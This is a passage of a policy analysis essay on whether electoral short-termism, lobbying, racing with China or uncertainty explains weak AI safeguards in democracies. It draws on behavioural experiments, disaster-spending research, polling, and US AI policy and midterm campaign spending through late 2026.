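Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing short-termism and rivalry directly, and it suggests that rivalry does more damage. It may even understate the damage from rivalry, because a player who takes too much from the pool does not reduce what others in the same generation earn. A player who holds back therefore gives up the same amount whatever the others do. In an AI race, a country that holds back while its rival does not could also lose wealth or security to that rival.

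On the other hand, the game probably makes short-termism look milder than it is. The players knew that giving up half of what they could have taken would work, while a government considering an AI safeguard has to guess at the benefit. The lone decision-makers also did not answer to anyone who wanted them to take more.

### Making successors harder to ignore

Some experiments try to represent future generations in the decision. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) asked some participants to negotiate with the others on behalf of an imaginary future generation. They reasoned that people not yet born have no direct influence on today's decisions, so the living tend to favour the present. Testori and Lo Iacono (2026) report in *When money is not enough* that groups with such a representative preferred the sustainable option more strongly than groups without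 one.

The representative might have produced this result by making better arguments, by making selfish choices embarrassing, or just by reminding people that a later group existed. Testori and Lo Iacono tested the last and simplest of these explanations by varying whether players knew about the next group.

In Testori and Lo Iacono's game, groups of four drew on a common resource for ten rounds. In each round a player could take 11 percent of what was left, which shrank the resource, or 5 percent, which let it grow slightly, or nothing. Some groups learned that if at least a set amount remained at the end, a new group would inherit it. Some groups, both with and without this knowledge, received a bonus of a third for taking 5 percent. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 1,167 and then 1,093 Americans from different online pools.

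Knowing about the next group made players more likely to leave enough behind. The bonus alone did not, but combining the two worked best. This suggests that people may neglect their successors partly because they are not reminded of them, and that a modest subsidy may achieve little unless people also have a reason to care. The study also shows how easily an experiment's wording can affect its results. In Hauser's game, everyone knew about later generations from the start, which may be one reason so many players cooperated.

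Testori and Lo Iacono note that letting players punish one another also reduced overuse in a game much like Hauser's. Punishment is more practical for rival states than a binding vote because it does not need a central authority.

These games show that attention to successors can change a decision made in a single sitting. None tested whether a real office or assembly can sustain that attention for years, and none had a representative whom an interest group could capture, ministers could ignore or the next parliament could abolish.

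### Why voters discount later benefits

Survey experiments come closer to politics because they ask ordinary citizens about public policy. Researchers describe a policy to a large sample and randomly vary a detail, such as the year its benefits arrive.

Voters may support a policy less when its benefits come later because they are impatient or because they doubt the government will deliver. Suppose two voters value a benefit of 100 in ten years at about 60 today. One is impatient and discounts the future by 5 percent a year. The other is patient but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the government will deliver. A guarantee that raised the second voter's confidence to 90 percent would raise the benefit's value to that voter to 90, but it would not affect the first voter, who never doubted the promise.

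Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They had raised the question in an earlier conference paper, *Does Timing Matter?*, which used an experiment in a nationally representative online survey of Americans. They found that delay significantly reduced support for a policy, and that much of the drop came from uncertainty. People doubted that the policy would have the promised effects so far ahead and that politicians would stick to it.

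Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that people were impatient, or that they discounted later benefits because they expected to be better off by then and to need them less. In further survey experiments published in 2017, they again found no sign of a radically short-sighted public.

Reasonable doubt about a policy is not short-termism, but the experiment does not show whether voters' doubts are reasonable or exaggerated.

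Both kinds of doubt apply to AI safeguards. Better evidence that tests can detect dangerous systems would reduce the first, but would not reassure a voter who expects the next government to close the testing office.

Christensen and Rapeli (2021), in *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies with several randomly varied features, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. People slightly preferred policies that delivered benefits sooner, but they were less impatient than many scholars had assumed. People with more education were more likely to choose benefits in the distant future.

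Political trust made no difference to how people responded to delay. This is surprising if voters discount later benefits because they expect politicians to break their promises, since trusting voters should then mind delay less. Doubt about whether policies work may matter more than doubt about politicians. Or general trust may be the wrong measure, because a voter can trust the present government and still expect its successor to repeal the policy.

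Together with the experiments on shared resources, these surveys make it hard to blame democratic short-termism mainly on a public that does not care about the future. Politicians may still believe that the public does not care, and a minister who expects voters to punish a long-term policy will avoid it just as firmly even if that expectation is wrong.

### Whether talk of a race changes minds

Politicians such as Mike Johnson oppose AI rules, arguing that restraint would give China the lead. The surveys on delay do not test this argument, which might reduce support for safeguards even among voters who are patient and trust their government.

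A simple experiment would show half the participants a statement about the race with China, then ask all of them whether they support mandatory safety testing. Lower support among those who saw the statement could come from voters who want to beat China whatever China does, for whom the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It could also come from voters who would be happy to hold back if China did the same, for whom it is a stag hunt.

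A third group of respondents would help separate these views. They would read the same statement and then learn that China had accepted identical rules and that inspectors could check its compliance. Suppose support was 70 percent with no statement, 55 percent with the statement and 68 percent in the third group. Most of the voters who had changed their minds would then want assurance that China was complying rather than victory over it. If support stayed at 55 percent, a verified treaty would not win them back.

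If about half of the public supports a rule, such a study would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points. It would also measure only the effect of reading one message once, whereas voters in a real campaign hear both sides many times.

### From players to governments

The sums at stake in these experiments were tiny. Hauser's players received 50 cents for taking part and could earn up to a dollar more, and the prize in the race game was £2. Hauser and colleagues cite studies in which online workers cooperated about as much as people in laboratories who played for roughly ten times the money. This suggests that the difference between one dollar and ten matters little, but it is little evidence of how a government would act when it thinks its national security is at stake.

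In Hauser's experiments, pools were less likely to survive, even with voting, when the group could safely take less and each player had to give up more. Each ten-unit cut in the safe amount reduced the chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. If people respond to such small changes in what they must give up, the high rates of cooperation in these games may not carry over to decisions in which restraint could cost a country billions of dollars.

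The participants are also unlike the people who govern. Online workers are more varied than the students in many laboratory studies, but few have run anything like a ministry. Politicians reach office by winning contests, so they may be more competitive than average. They also decide on behalf of others, and someone who would happily give up 50 cents for a stranger might think it wrong to give up the public's money or safety.

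Other differences suggest that the experimental results are too pessimistic. Players could not talk to each other in the race or in Bayle and colleagues' three-person game. Governments can negotiate, exchange inspectors and build reputations over decades. Hauser and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which communication and reputation helped groups avoid a shared loss. Governments also have expert advisers, whereas about half of the people who tried to join Hauser's experiment failed questions about the rules.

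For these reasons, the percentages are a poor guide to how often governments would race or pace. The experiments are more useful for testing general claims about motives. Almost everyone made sacrifices for those who come later when they decided alone, which challenges the claim that people will not do so. But whoever shares the pool, good intentions among most of them are not enough if one defector can ruin the result.

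Survey experiments have less of a sampling problem because they question voters, the people whose views they try to measure. Their weakness, as with other polls, is that respondents face no consequences for their answers.

None of these experiments combines an election with a race. Researchers could do so by giving each company or country a leader whom other participants could vote out between rounds. Comparing these leaders with leaders who could not be voted out would show whether the need to win votes makes people race more, and whether the answer changes when voters can see what the rival is doing.

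## What polls, election records and country comparisons show

Election results lack the controls of an experiment, but they record the choices of the people who decide who governs. Disaster policy in the United States is a good case for studying how voters treat prevention, because the federal government spends money both before and after floods, storms and fires, and spends much more in some counties than in others.

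### How American voters treat disaster spending

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines records of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, federal spending and disaster damage for about 3,100 US counties. It sorts the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control.

Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections, because places like coastal Florida and Iowa differ in much besides their disaster spending. They removed changes that affected the whole country in a given year, and adjusted for the damage each county had suffered and how it had voted four years earlier. This let them estimate how well the president's party did when a county received an unusual amount of either kind of disaster spending in the three years before an election.

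When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and the margin of error allows for a gain of only about 0.1 points from the same increase.

Federal budgets were just as lopsided. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that relief spending had grown partly because critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims afterwards.

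Healy and Malhotra also estimated that raising preparedness by 1 percent over two four-year election cycles lowered damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. On average, $6.7 million of spending avoided $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Savings continue in later cycles, but they shrink as flood defences wear out and are worth less in today's money. With interest at 4 percent a year and wear at 6 percent, each cycle's savings are worth about two-thirds of the previous cycle's, and the total comes to about $15 for each dollar spent.

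That figure is imprecise, because the margin of error on the 0.105 percent runs from about 0.02 to 0.19, which puts the total between $3 and $27. Even $3 would make preparedness a good investment. But Healy and Malhotra point out that their estimate is an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the best project it turned down would probably save somewhat less.

### Whether the voters were short-sighted

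Despite the paper's title, Healy and Malhotra doubt that short-sightedness explains their results. Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters did not seem to care only about the most recent benefits. This test is indirect because it measures how voters respond to past benefits, which is weak evidence of how they value future ones.

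In a second test, Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from money for communities and found that only the payments won votes. Relief for communities, such as grants for clearing debris, also arrived after the disaster but won none, so impatience cannot easily explain the difference. Voters seem to have rewarded money they received personally. Too little preparedness money went to individuals to tell whether voters would have rewarded that too.

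Like the debris grants, an AI safeguard would benefit everyone without paying anyone, so a government might get little credit for it even if it worked before the next election.

### Challenges to the finding

Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more relief, about 1.8 percent more for each extra percentage point of the party's vote share at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra controlled for past votes, but they could not observe everything that politicians knew. If a president sent relief to places where support was already rising, the relief would appear to have won votes that the party would have gained anyway.

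Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, questions whether such election data reveal what voters want. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports surveys that asked voters directly. In 2021, 69 percent of 2,932 American respondents wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. When respondents rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising it on relief. Respondents were told that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for the increase.

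Because people can support spending in a survey without having to pay for it, the researchers also looked at votes on actual spending. They found 11 general-election referendums from 1990 to 2022 that were proposed by state legislatures and dealt only with disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of them, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of all legislature-proposed referendums in general elections over a similar period. One of the nine was a New Jersey measure that provided $400 million for dams and flood control. With so few cases, the difference in approval rates means little, and some of the votes followed a disaster, when it is easiest to win support for prevention. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the public dislikes paying for prevention.

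Between 2021 and 2023, as the Covid-19 pandemic receded, support for more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 points, more than twice as much as support for more spending on relief.

These findings do not necessarily contradict Healy and Malhotra, who may have measured what happens to a policy that voters like but do not notice. A presidential election combines hundreds of policies, and few voters know what their county received for flood control. The survey about governors supplied that information, and a referendum puts a single policy before voters.

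Researchers can disagree about what a single survey result means. Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who were trying to explain public opposition to disaster preparedness, asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* treats the same answer as evidence of public support, because the government spends a far smaller share on preparedness.

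Politicians may misread the public too. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research published in 2022, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about disaster relief than preparedness. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise their work on preparedness, so voters have little chance to reward it. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind the American surveys, thinks officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more in prevention. His advice is safest for officials who can make sure voters hear about their prevention work.

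Voters may also doubt that preparedness will work. Hartmann asked people in southern Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament. They preferred candidates who had worked on relief to those who had worked on preparedness, but they valued successful preparedness about as much as successful relief. The region floods almost every year, so few people there could have doubted the need for preparation. Hartmann concludes that they expected less from it than from relief.

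Hartmann's respondents also showed signs of learning. Each made six choices, and those who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed became more likely to reward it. Voters would find it harder to learn this way about a safeguard against an AI disaster that has never happened.

### Spending before elections

If governments think voters reward visible benefits, public spending should rise before elections, a pattern economists call a political budget cycle. In *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies*, Brender and Drazen (2005) looked for this pattern in 68 democracies between 1960 and 2001. They counted a country as a new democracy for its first four competitive elections.

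| Group | Countries | Rise in the deficit in an election year (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| All democracies | 68 | 0.35 |
| New democracies | 36 | 0.87 |
| Established democracies | 32 | 0.11 (not statistically significant) |

New democracies account for almost the whole pattern. Even among developed economies, the cycle disappears once Brender and Drazen leave out Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey, which all became new democracies during the period. They suggest that voters in new democracies lack electoral experience and information about public finances, while voters in established democracies recognise and punish the manipulation.

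There is little evidence that the cycle weakens with each election, as it should if experience is the cure. The deficit rose by about 1.5 percent of GDP at a new democracy's first election, by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 percent at the next three, and by 0.7 percent at later ones. The last figure is not statistically significant, but it is too imprecise to show that the cycle had disappeared.

More recent data suggest that established democracies also raise spending before elections. In *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, Afonso, Alves and Leal (2026) used quarterly data from 2000 to 2024 and found that government spending, excluding interest on debt, rose by about 0.49 percent of GDP in the year before an election. Eleven of the 27 countries left communist rule around 1990, but they had held more than four elections well before 2024.

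Spending rose only before elections held on schedule, which fits the idea that governments plan the increase. Coalitions and governments with high debts raised spending less. About a fifth of the increase was public investment, and some of that began before the election year. This investment is hard to explain with a simple theory in which elections make governments neglect the future, although a government could still favour projects that voters will notice over those that would do the most good.

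Published research probably overstates these cycles. *Political Budget Cycles*, a statistical review of more than 1,700 regressions from 58 studies, concludes that leaders do manipulate budgets to win re-election, but significantly less than scholars have claimed.

The cycles are also only indirect evidence about safeguards. A government could raise public-sector pay before an election and still fund an AI testing agency. To show that elections harm long-term protection, researchers would need to find that governments cut or delayed it as polling day approached.

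### Elected governments that imposed early costs

The American pension reforms of 1977 and 1983, which Jacobs studied, show that elected governments sometimes ask voters to pay before they benefit. The next presidential elections showed no consistent penalty for doing so. Jimmy Carter signed the 1977 law and lost in 1980, but Ronald Reagan signed the 1983 law and won 49 of the 50 states in 1984. The economy probably mattered much more than pension taxes in both elections.

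Canada, another of the countries in Jacobs's book, raised contributions to its public pension plan from less than 6 percent of covered earnings in 1996 to 9.9 percent in 2003. The governing Liberals, who introduced the increase, won the elections of 1997 and 2000.

These cases show that elected governments sometimes make early sacrifices, but not how often. They may also make such sacrifices look easier than they would be for AI. In 1983 the American pension system was months from being unable to pay full benefits on time, so Congress had to prevent a crisis that voters would have noticed before the next election. Pension officials could also project costs from long records of births, deaths and wages, while governments have no comparable record of AI disasters.

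### Democracies and autocracies

To tell whether elections cause short-termism, we also need to know how governments behave without competitive elections. Brender and Drazen excluded non-democracies from their main analysis because spending to win votes makes sense only if votes can remove a government. They argue that a budget cycle in non-democracies would weaken the theory.

There is some sign that deficits also rise in election years in non-democracies. When Brender and Drazen included non-democracies in an analysis of the years 1975 to 1995, the deficit rose by 0.63 percent of GDP in election years. In democracies alone, over their full study period, it rose by 0.33 percent. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it doesn't support the idea that autocrats ignore the electoral calendar. Min Shi and Jakob Svensson, who also studied both kinds of country, suggested that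 dictators might spend more even before sham elections to remove signs of discontent.

Longer-term outcomes are harder to compare. Someone could use the climate records of Britain and China to praise or condemn either political system. Britain has cut its greenhouse gas emissions by about half since 1990, while China's carbon dioxide emissions have more than quadrupled. But Britain was already rich in 1990 and now imports many goods that China makes, and China has built more wind and solar power than any other country.

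Public investment raises similar problems. China invests about 40 percent of its GDP, roughly twice the American share, but this figure includes private investment. It also includes unwanted apartment blocks as well as flood barriers, so a high total does not show that a government is planning for the long term.

Averages across many countries can also mislead, because democracies tend to be richer than autocracies. For example, every rich country might spend 5 percent of its income on long-term protection and every poor country 2 percent, whatever its political system. If 80 percent of democracies were rich but only 30 percent of autocracies were, democracies would spend 4.4 percent on average and autocracies 2.9 percent. Elections would appear to make governments plan further ahead even though they had no effect.

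Researchers can adjust for wealth, but other differences between countries are harder to measure. An autocrat who controls the press and official statistics can hide a failed project or a missed climate target. Democracies may look worse only because journalists and opposition parties expose their failures.

Studying the same country before and after it gains or loses competitive elections would avoid some of these problems. But political change often comes with economic upheaval. For this reason, Brender and Drazen left out elections in the first two years after communist rule ended.

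The most important comparison for AI is between the United States and China. But the two countries differ in wealth, history and much else, so comparing them cannot show how elections alone affect how far ahead a government plans.

### What Americans say about AI

Polls on AI in 2025 and 2026 do not suggest that American voters are demanding faster development. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center reported that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly. The question was about speed, not what the government should do. Someone could think AI is moving too fast but not trust officials to slow it down, or want American companies to slow down only if Chinese companies do the same.

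Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll, published in October 2025, in which 64 percent of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That same month, the institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. The poll may still be accurate, but a campaigning organisation may choose questions that favour its cause.

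Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll to corroborate the 64 percent figure. That poll, from May 2023, found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, but people can believe a technology is risky without wanting to delay it.

In other 2023 polls reported by Roussel and colleagues, 43 percent of YouGov respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and about 60 percent of the public supported a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. If both figures are accurate, some people who wanted a pause must have had other reasons, such as worries about jobs or false information. Because the questions differ, these polls cannot show whether opinion hardened between 2023 and 2026.

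The condition that superintelligence must first be "demonstrably safe" also makes delay seem to have almost no downside. Few people would say they want an unsafe system. A harder question would add that waiting could delay new medicines or let China develop superintelligence first. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* tests commitment better, because its question about governors mentioned higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Until pollsters ask about similar trade-offs, the 64 percent is better evidence of what people want than of what they would give up for it.

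### Why popular policies may not win votes

Neither Pew's question about speed nor the question about superintelligence measures how much AI matters to voters compared with prices, health care or immigration. A politician deciding whether to support a safeguard needs to know how many people would change their vote because of it.

A safeguard that most voters support can still lose a government votes, depending on how many people on each side would switch parties over it. In a hypothetical electorate of 100 people, 64 favour a safeguard and 36 oppose it. If two supporters and four opponents would switch parties over the issue, a government that adopts the safeguard loses two votes overall. If six supporters and four opponents would switch, it gains two.

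Pollsters measure an issue's priority in several ways, which can give very different impressions. If they ask whether each issue on a list is important, respondents can choose as many as they like, so an issue such as AI may score well without being anyone's main concern. They can instead ask an open question, as Gallup does when it asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. This is a stricter test, but it may miss an issue that ranks second or third for many people.

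Unprompted answers can mislead too. In the surveys of disaster policy, 30 percent of respondents mentioned prevention before the researchers raised it, but the question had already asked about disaster spending. The answers show that prevention comes to mind when people think about disasters, but they don't show whether people consider disasters when they vote.

Election results are also a weak measure of how much AI matters to voters. A candidate who supports AI safeguards may win because of the economy, and even in a national contest such as the 2026 midterms, people vote on AI together with every other issue. A survey could instead ask people to choose between candidates who differ on both AI and an issue they already care about, such as taxes. The number who chose the candidate with their preferred AI policy, despite preferring the other candidate's tax policy, would predict votes better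 than the number who supported the AI policy.

An issue can influence a government even if it decides few votes. In Healy and Malhotra's data, a tenfold rise in disaster relief was associated with a gain of less than one percentage point in vote share, which could still decide a close race. A small group of voters who care strongly about AI could have a similar effect in competitive districts.

If AI ranks low among voters' priorities, a government can adopt safeguards without much fear of losing an election over them. If it refused, there would have to be another explanation, such as lobbying by companies or fear of a rival country. Low priority could also give companies more influence, because politicians who please them would risk few votes.

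A serious accident could quickly make AI a higher priority, and voters might then demand the safeguards that governments had put off. But if they behaved like the voters in Healy and Malhotra's data, they would mainly reward the government for compensating victims, and politicians would still have little electoral reason to prevent the next accident.

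## How elected governments have handled AI since 2023

Elected governments' actions on AI since 2023 are evidence about their motives, because the four main explanations for weak AI rules in democracies lead us to expect different behaviour.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Electoral impatience | Governments adopt costly safeguards soon after an election and avoid them as the next one approaches. |
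| Industry lobbying | Policy follows the wishes of the best-organised companies and changes when those wishes change. |
| Sincere belief in racing | Governments refuse rules that slow development, even popular ones, but work hard to keep the technology from rivals. |
| Reasonable uncertainty | Governments start with cheap steps that reveal more about the risks, then tighten the rules if the evidence of danger grows. |

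A government can believe in racing, or be reasonably uncertain, without being short-termist, and more than one of these explanations can be true of the same government. The most useful decisions to study are therefore those for which the explanations imply different choices.

### From voluntary promises to an American race

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised to test their systems before release and share information about risks. An executive order that October required developers of the most powerful systems to give the government their safety test results. But the British think tank Chatham House judges that the order emphasized innovation and private investment and placed few binding limits on developers.

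All four explanations fit this light regulation. Biden planned to run for re-election a year later, the companies had agreed to the promises, officials wanted to stay ahead of China, and nobody had much evidence about how dangerous the systems were.

President Trump's decision to rescind the order in January 2025 is harder to explain by uncertainty about the risks. An unsure government had good reason to keep the reporting rule, which cost companies little and gave officials information. Trump's administration did keep a testing office in the Commerce Department, and in its July 2025 action plan it directed that office to evaluate leading models for threats to national security. But the plan's main aim was to speed up development, which lobbying or a belief in racing other countries would explain better than uncertainty.

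The timing also makes the simplest version of electoral impatience a less likely explanation. Trump had just won an election, so voters would have had almost four years to forget the drawbacks of any safeguard. He has no re-election motive of his own, because the Constitution bars him from winning a third term.

However, a term limit does not necessarily make a president think further ahead. A second-term president who counted only savings during his time in office would give no weight to savings that arrived six years later, because he would certainly be gone. He would have less reason than other presidents to fear voters, but also less reason to expect credit for a benefit that arrived in the 2030s. His party would still face voters in the 2026 midterms, and he would still need its votes in Congress.

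### Overriding the states

Several American states passed their own AI laws while Congress passed no comprehensive one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most such state laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, since the ban's main champion, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

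Electoral impatience could explain why a president would not propose safeguards, but it does much less to explain why he would work to stop other people's safeguards, especially when state politicians would take the blame for any downsides.

Lobbying is a more natural explanation, because a large part of the AI industry wanted one light national standard to replace the state laws. But a president who believed in racing China might want the same thing, because fifty sets of rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. The Senate vote shows that the industry could not always get its way in Congress, whatever its influence on the White House.

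Decisions about chip exports make it easier to tell whether a government is responding to lobbying or trying to win a race. A government determined to beat China should want to deny it the best hardware, but the American chipmaker Nvidia wanted to sell there. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, which was more powerful than any the United States had previously allowed it to export there, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That is a coherent racing strategy, but we would also expect Nvidia to make this argument because it profits from the sales.

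### June 2026: the government intervenes

The Trump administration became more intrusive in June 2026. Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

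These events are evidence against the view that the industry simply dictates policy, since few regulations would be less welcome to a leading company than being forced to withdraw its best products for 19 days. They also fit poorly with an explanation based on electoral impatience, because the midterms were less than five months away. But most of the burden fell on one company and its customers, and few voters would have noticed.

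Reasonable uncertainty is a better explanation. Models had become much more capable since 2023, and a government can reverse both early access and a temporary withdrawal as it learns more. But if uncertainty was the motive, we would expect officials to explain what they had learned and what would satisfy them. In early November, the news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

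Someone who favors racing to develop AI could also support the withdrawal, since export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, so some officials may have wanted to pressure the company. If the government applied the same power evenly to every developer, that would be stronger evidence that it was concerned about safety.

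### September 2026: companies ask to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and the heads of rival companies supported pacing, but House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because of China. The debate is an unusual test of the lobbying explanation, since company opposition cannot be the whole reason for refusing a safeguard that the companies themselves request.

Lobbying could still have played a part, because the industry was not united. Investors with large stakes in AI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were financing a campaign for light regulation. A chief executive who supports pacing in public also gives up nothing until a government acts. Johnson may have paid more attention to where companies put their money than to what their leaders said.

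Johnson spoke seven weeks before the midterms. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from later that month, in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. A politician who only wanted to please voters might have endorsed some restraint.

A sudden slowdown in AI could have hurt share prices and investment before the election. Rouhandeh (2026) reports in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that the Trump administration had bet its economic platform on AI. Republicans in Congress therefore had an electoral reason to avoid a moratorium, even if most voters liked the idea of safety standards.

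The more modest proposals from September would make a cleaner test. The computer scientists who signed that month's appeal wanted the government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Funding this research would have cost voters almost nothing before November and would not have slowed any company, so the election could hardly explain a refusal. Those who sincerely believed in racing would also have little reason to object, since better inspection tools would make it easier to catch China cheating.

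### What the campaign money bought

The midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first national elections in which rival AI groups spent heavily on both sides. They worked mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts their spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

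Two networks dominated. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national standard, and its largest donors included Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which Anthropic backed, wanted stronger safeguards. Each supported candidates from both parties.

Their biggest fight came in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future may therefore have punished one author of an AI law without getting a member of Congress who is friendlier to the industry.

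After that, the networks avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal records up to late October and found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Many of the candidates they backed in November were therefore likely to win anyway, so the networks' overall success rate would be weak evidence of their influence.

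The closest races give a better idea, though there are few of them:

| Race | What the groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Industry groups: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost, 46.7 to 51.1 percent |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won, 50.3 to 43.7 percent |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won, 51.5 to 46.4 percent |
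| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded, trailing 45.7 to 51.5 percent |

Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Public First described the night's results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but its candidate in Florida lost even though the group outspent its rival there by more than three to one.

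Party is a simpler explanation for these results than AI. Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate (St. George, 2026, *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*), and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks' television and digital ads also largely avoided AI.

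The elections show that money could not reliably protect the industry's political allies from defeat, but they do not rule out the lobbying explanation. A company whose campaign ads fail can still influence the wording of a bill that few voters follow, and legislators may remember the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores.

### Data centres and electricity bills

Voters expressed their views on the AI boom directly through local ballot measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, tracked 47 of these measures. The side that wanted restrictions won 46, with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. Ballotpedia, an election reference site that counts the measures differently, puts the record at 40 out of 41.

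The results are lopsided, but they come from places where residents cared enough to force a vote or where a developer had already proposed a project. More than 100 million Americans voted in each of the previous two midterms, so voters on the local measures amounted to roughly a quarter of one percent of a national electorate. Opposition also extended beyond those places. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed data centres in their own community.

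It is less clear whether the issue decided votes for Congress. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the reasons voters gave for their choice, at 1 percent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that most voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them.

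Most of this gap probably comes from the difference between the questions, since people can call many issues important but can pick only one as the most important. In an October survey, 35 percent of Americans named AI as one of the most important issues in their vote, and 85 percent named the economy. When the Associated Press asked voters for the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten said the economy and three in ten said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

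If the 1 percent figure is right, AI could have decided only very close races. Suppose 1 percent of South Carolina's voters chose Andrews over Graham because of AI. If they had voted for Graham instead, Andrews would still have won, by 2.4 percentage points rather than 4.4. But the figure may be too low, because some people who said they voted on the cost of living were probably thinking of electricity bills, which some of them blamed on data centres.

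Georgia shows how strong that connection can be. Electricity prices became a contentious issue there in 2025, when Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates utilities. In 2026 they won a third and took control for the first time since 1996, as Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine had called for a pause in data-centre construction. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after urging her opponent to impose one.

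Advocates on several sides have drawn larger conclusions. Climate Power, a climate campaign group, says its exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). This advantage does not show that the issue won votes, because voters who had already decided to support Democrats may also have preferred them on data centres.

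*The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which candidates or their allies ran ads about holding the industry to account. Democratic campaigns ran such ads more than four times as often as Republican ones. Campaigns usually test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so the count is decent evidence that Democrats expected these ads to help, though not that the ads worked. The search terms included "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", but nothing about catastrophic risk or superintelligence.

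A few candidates did raise those dangers. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wanted a ban on superintelligence and a new federal agency to regulate AI. But he tied AI closely to jobs and the cost of living, so his victory does not show how voters would have responded to a campaign only about catastrophe.

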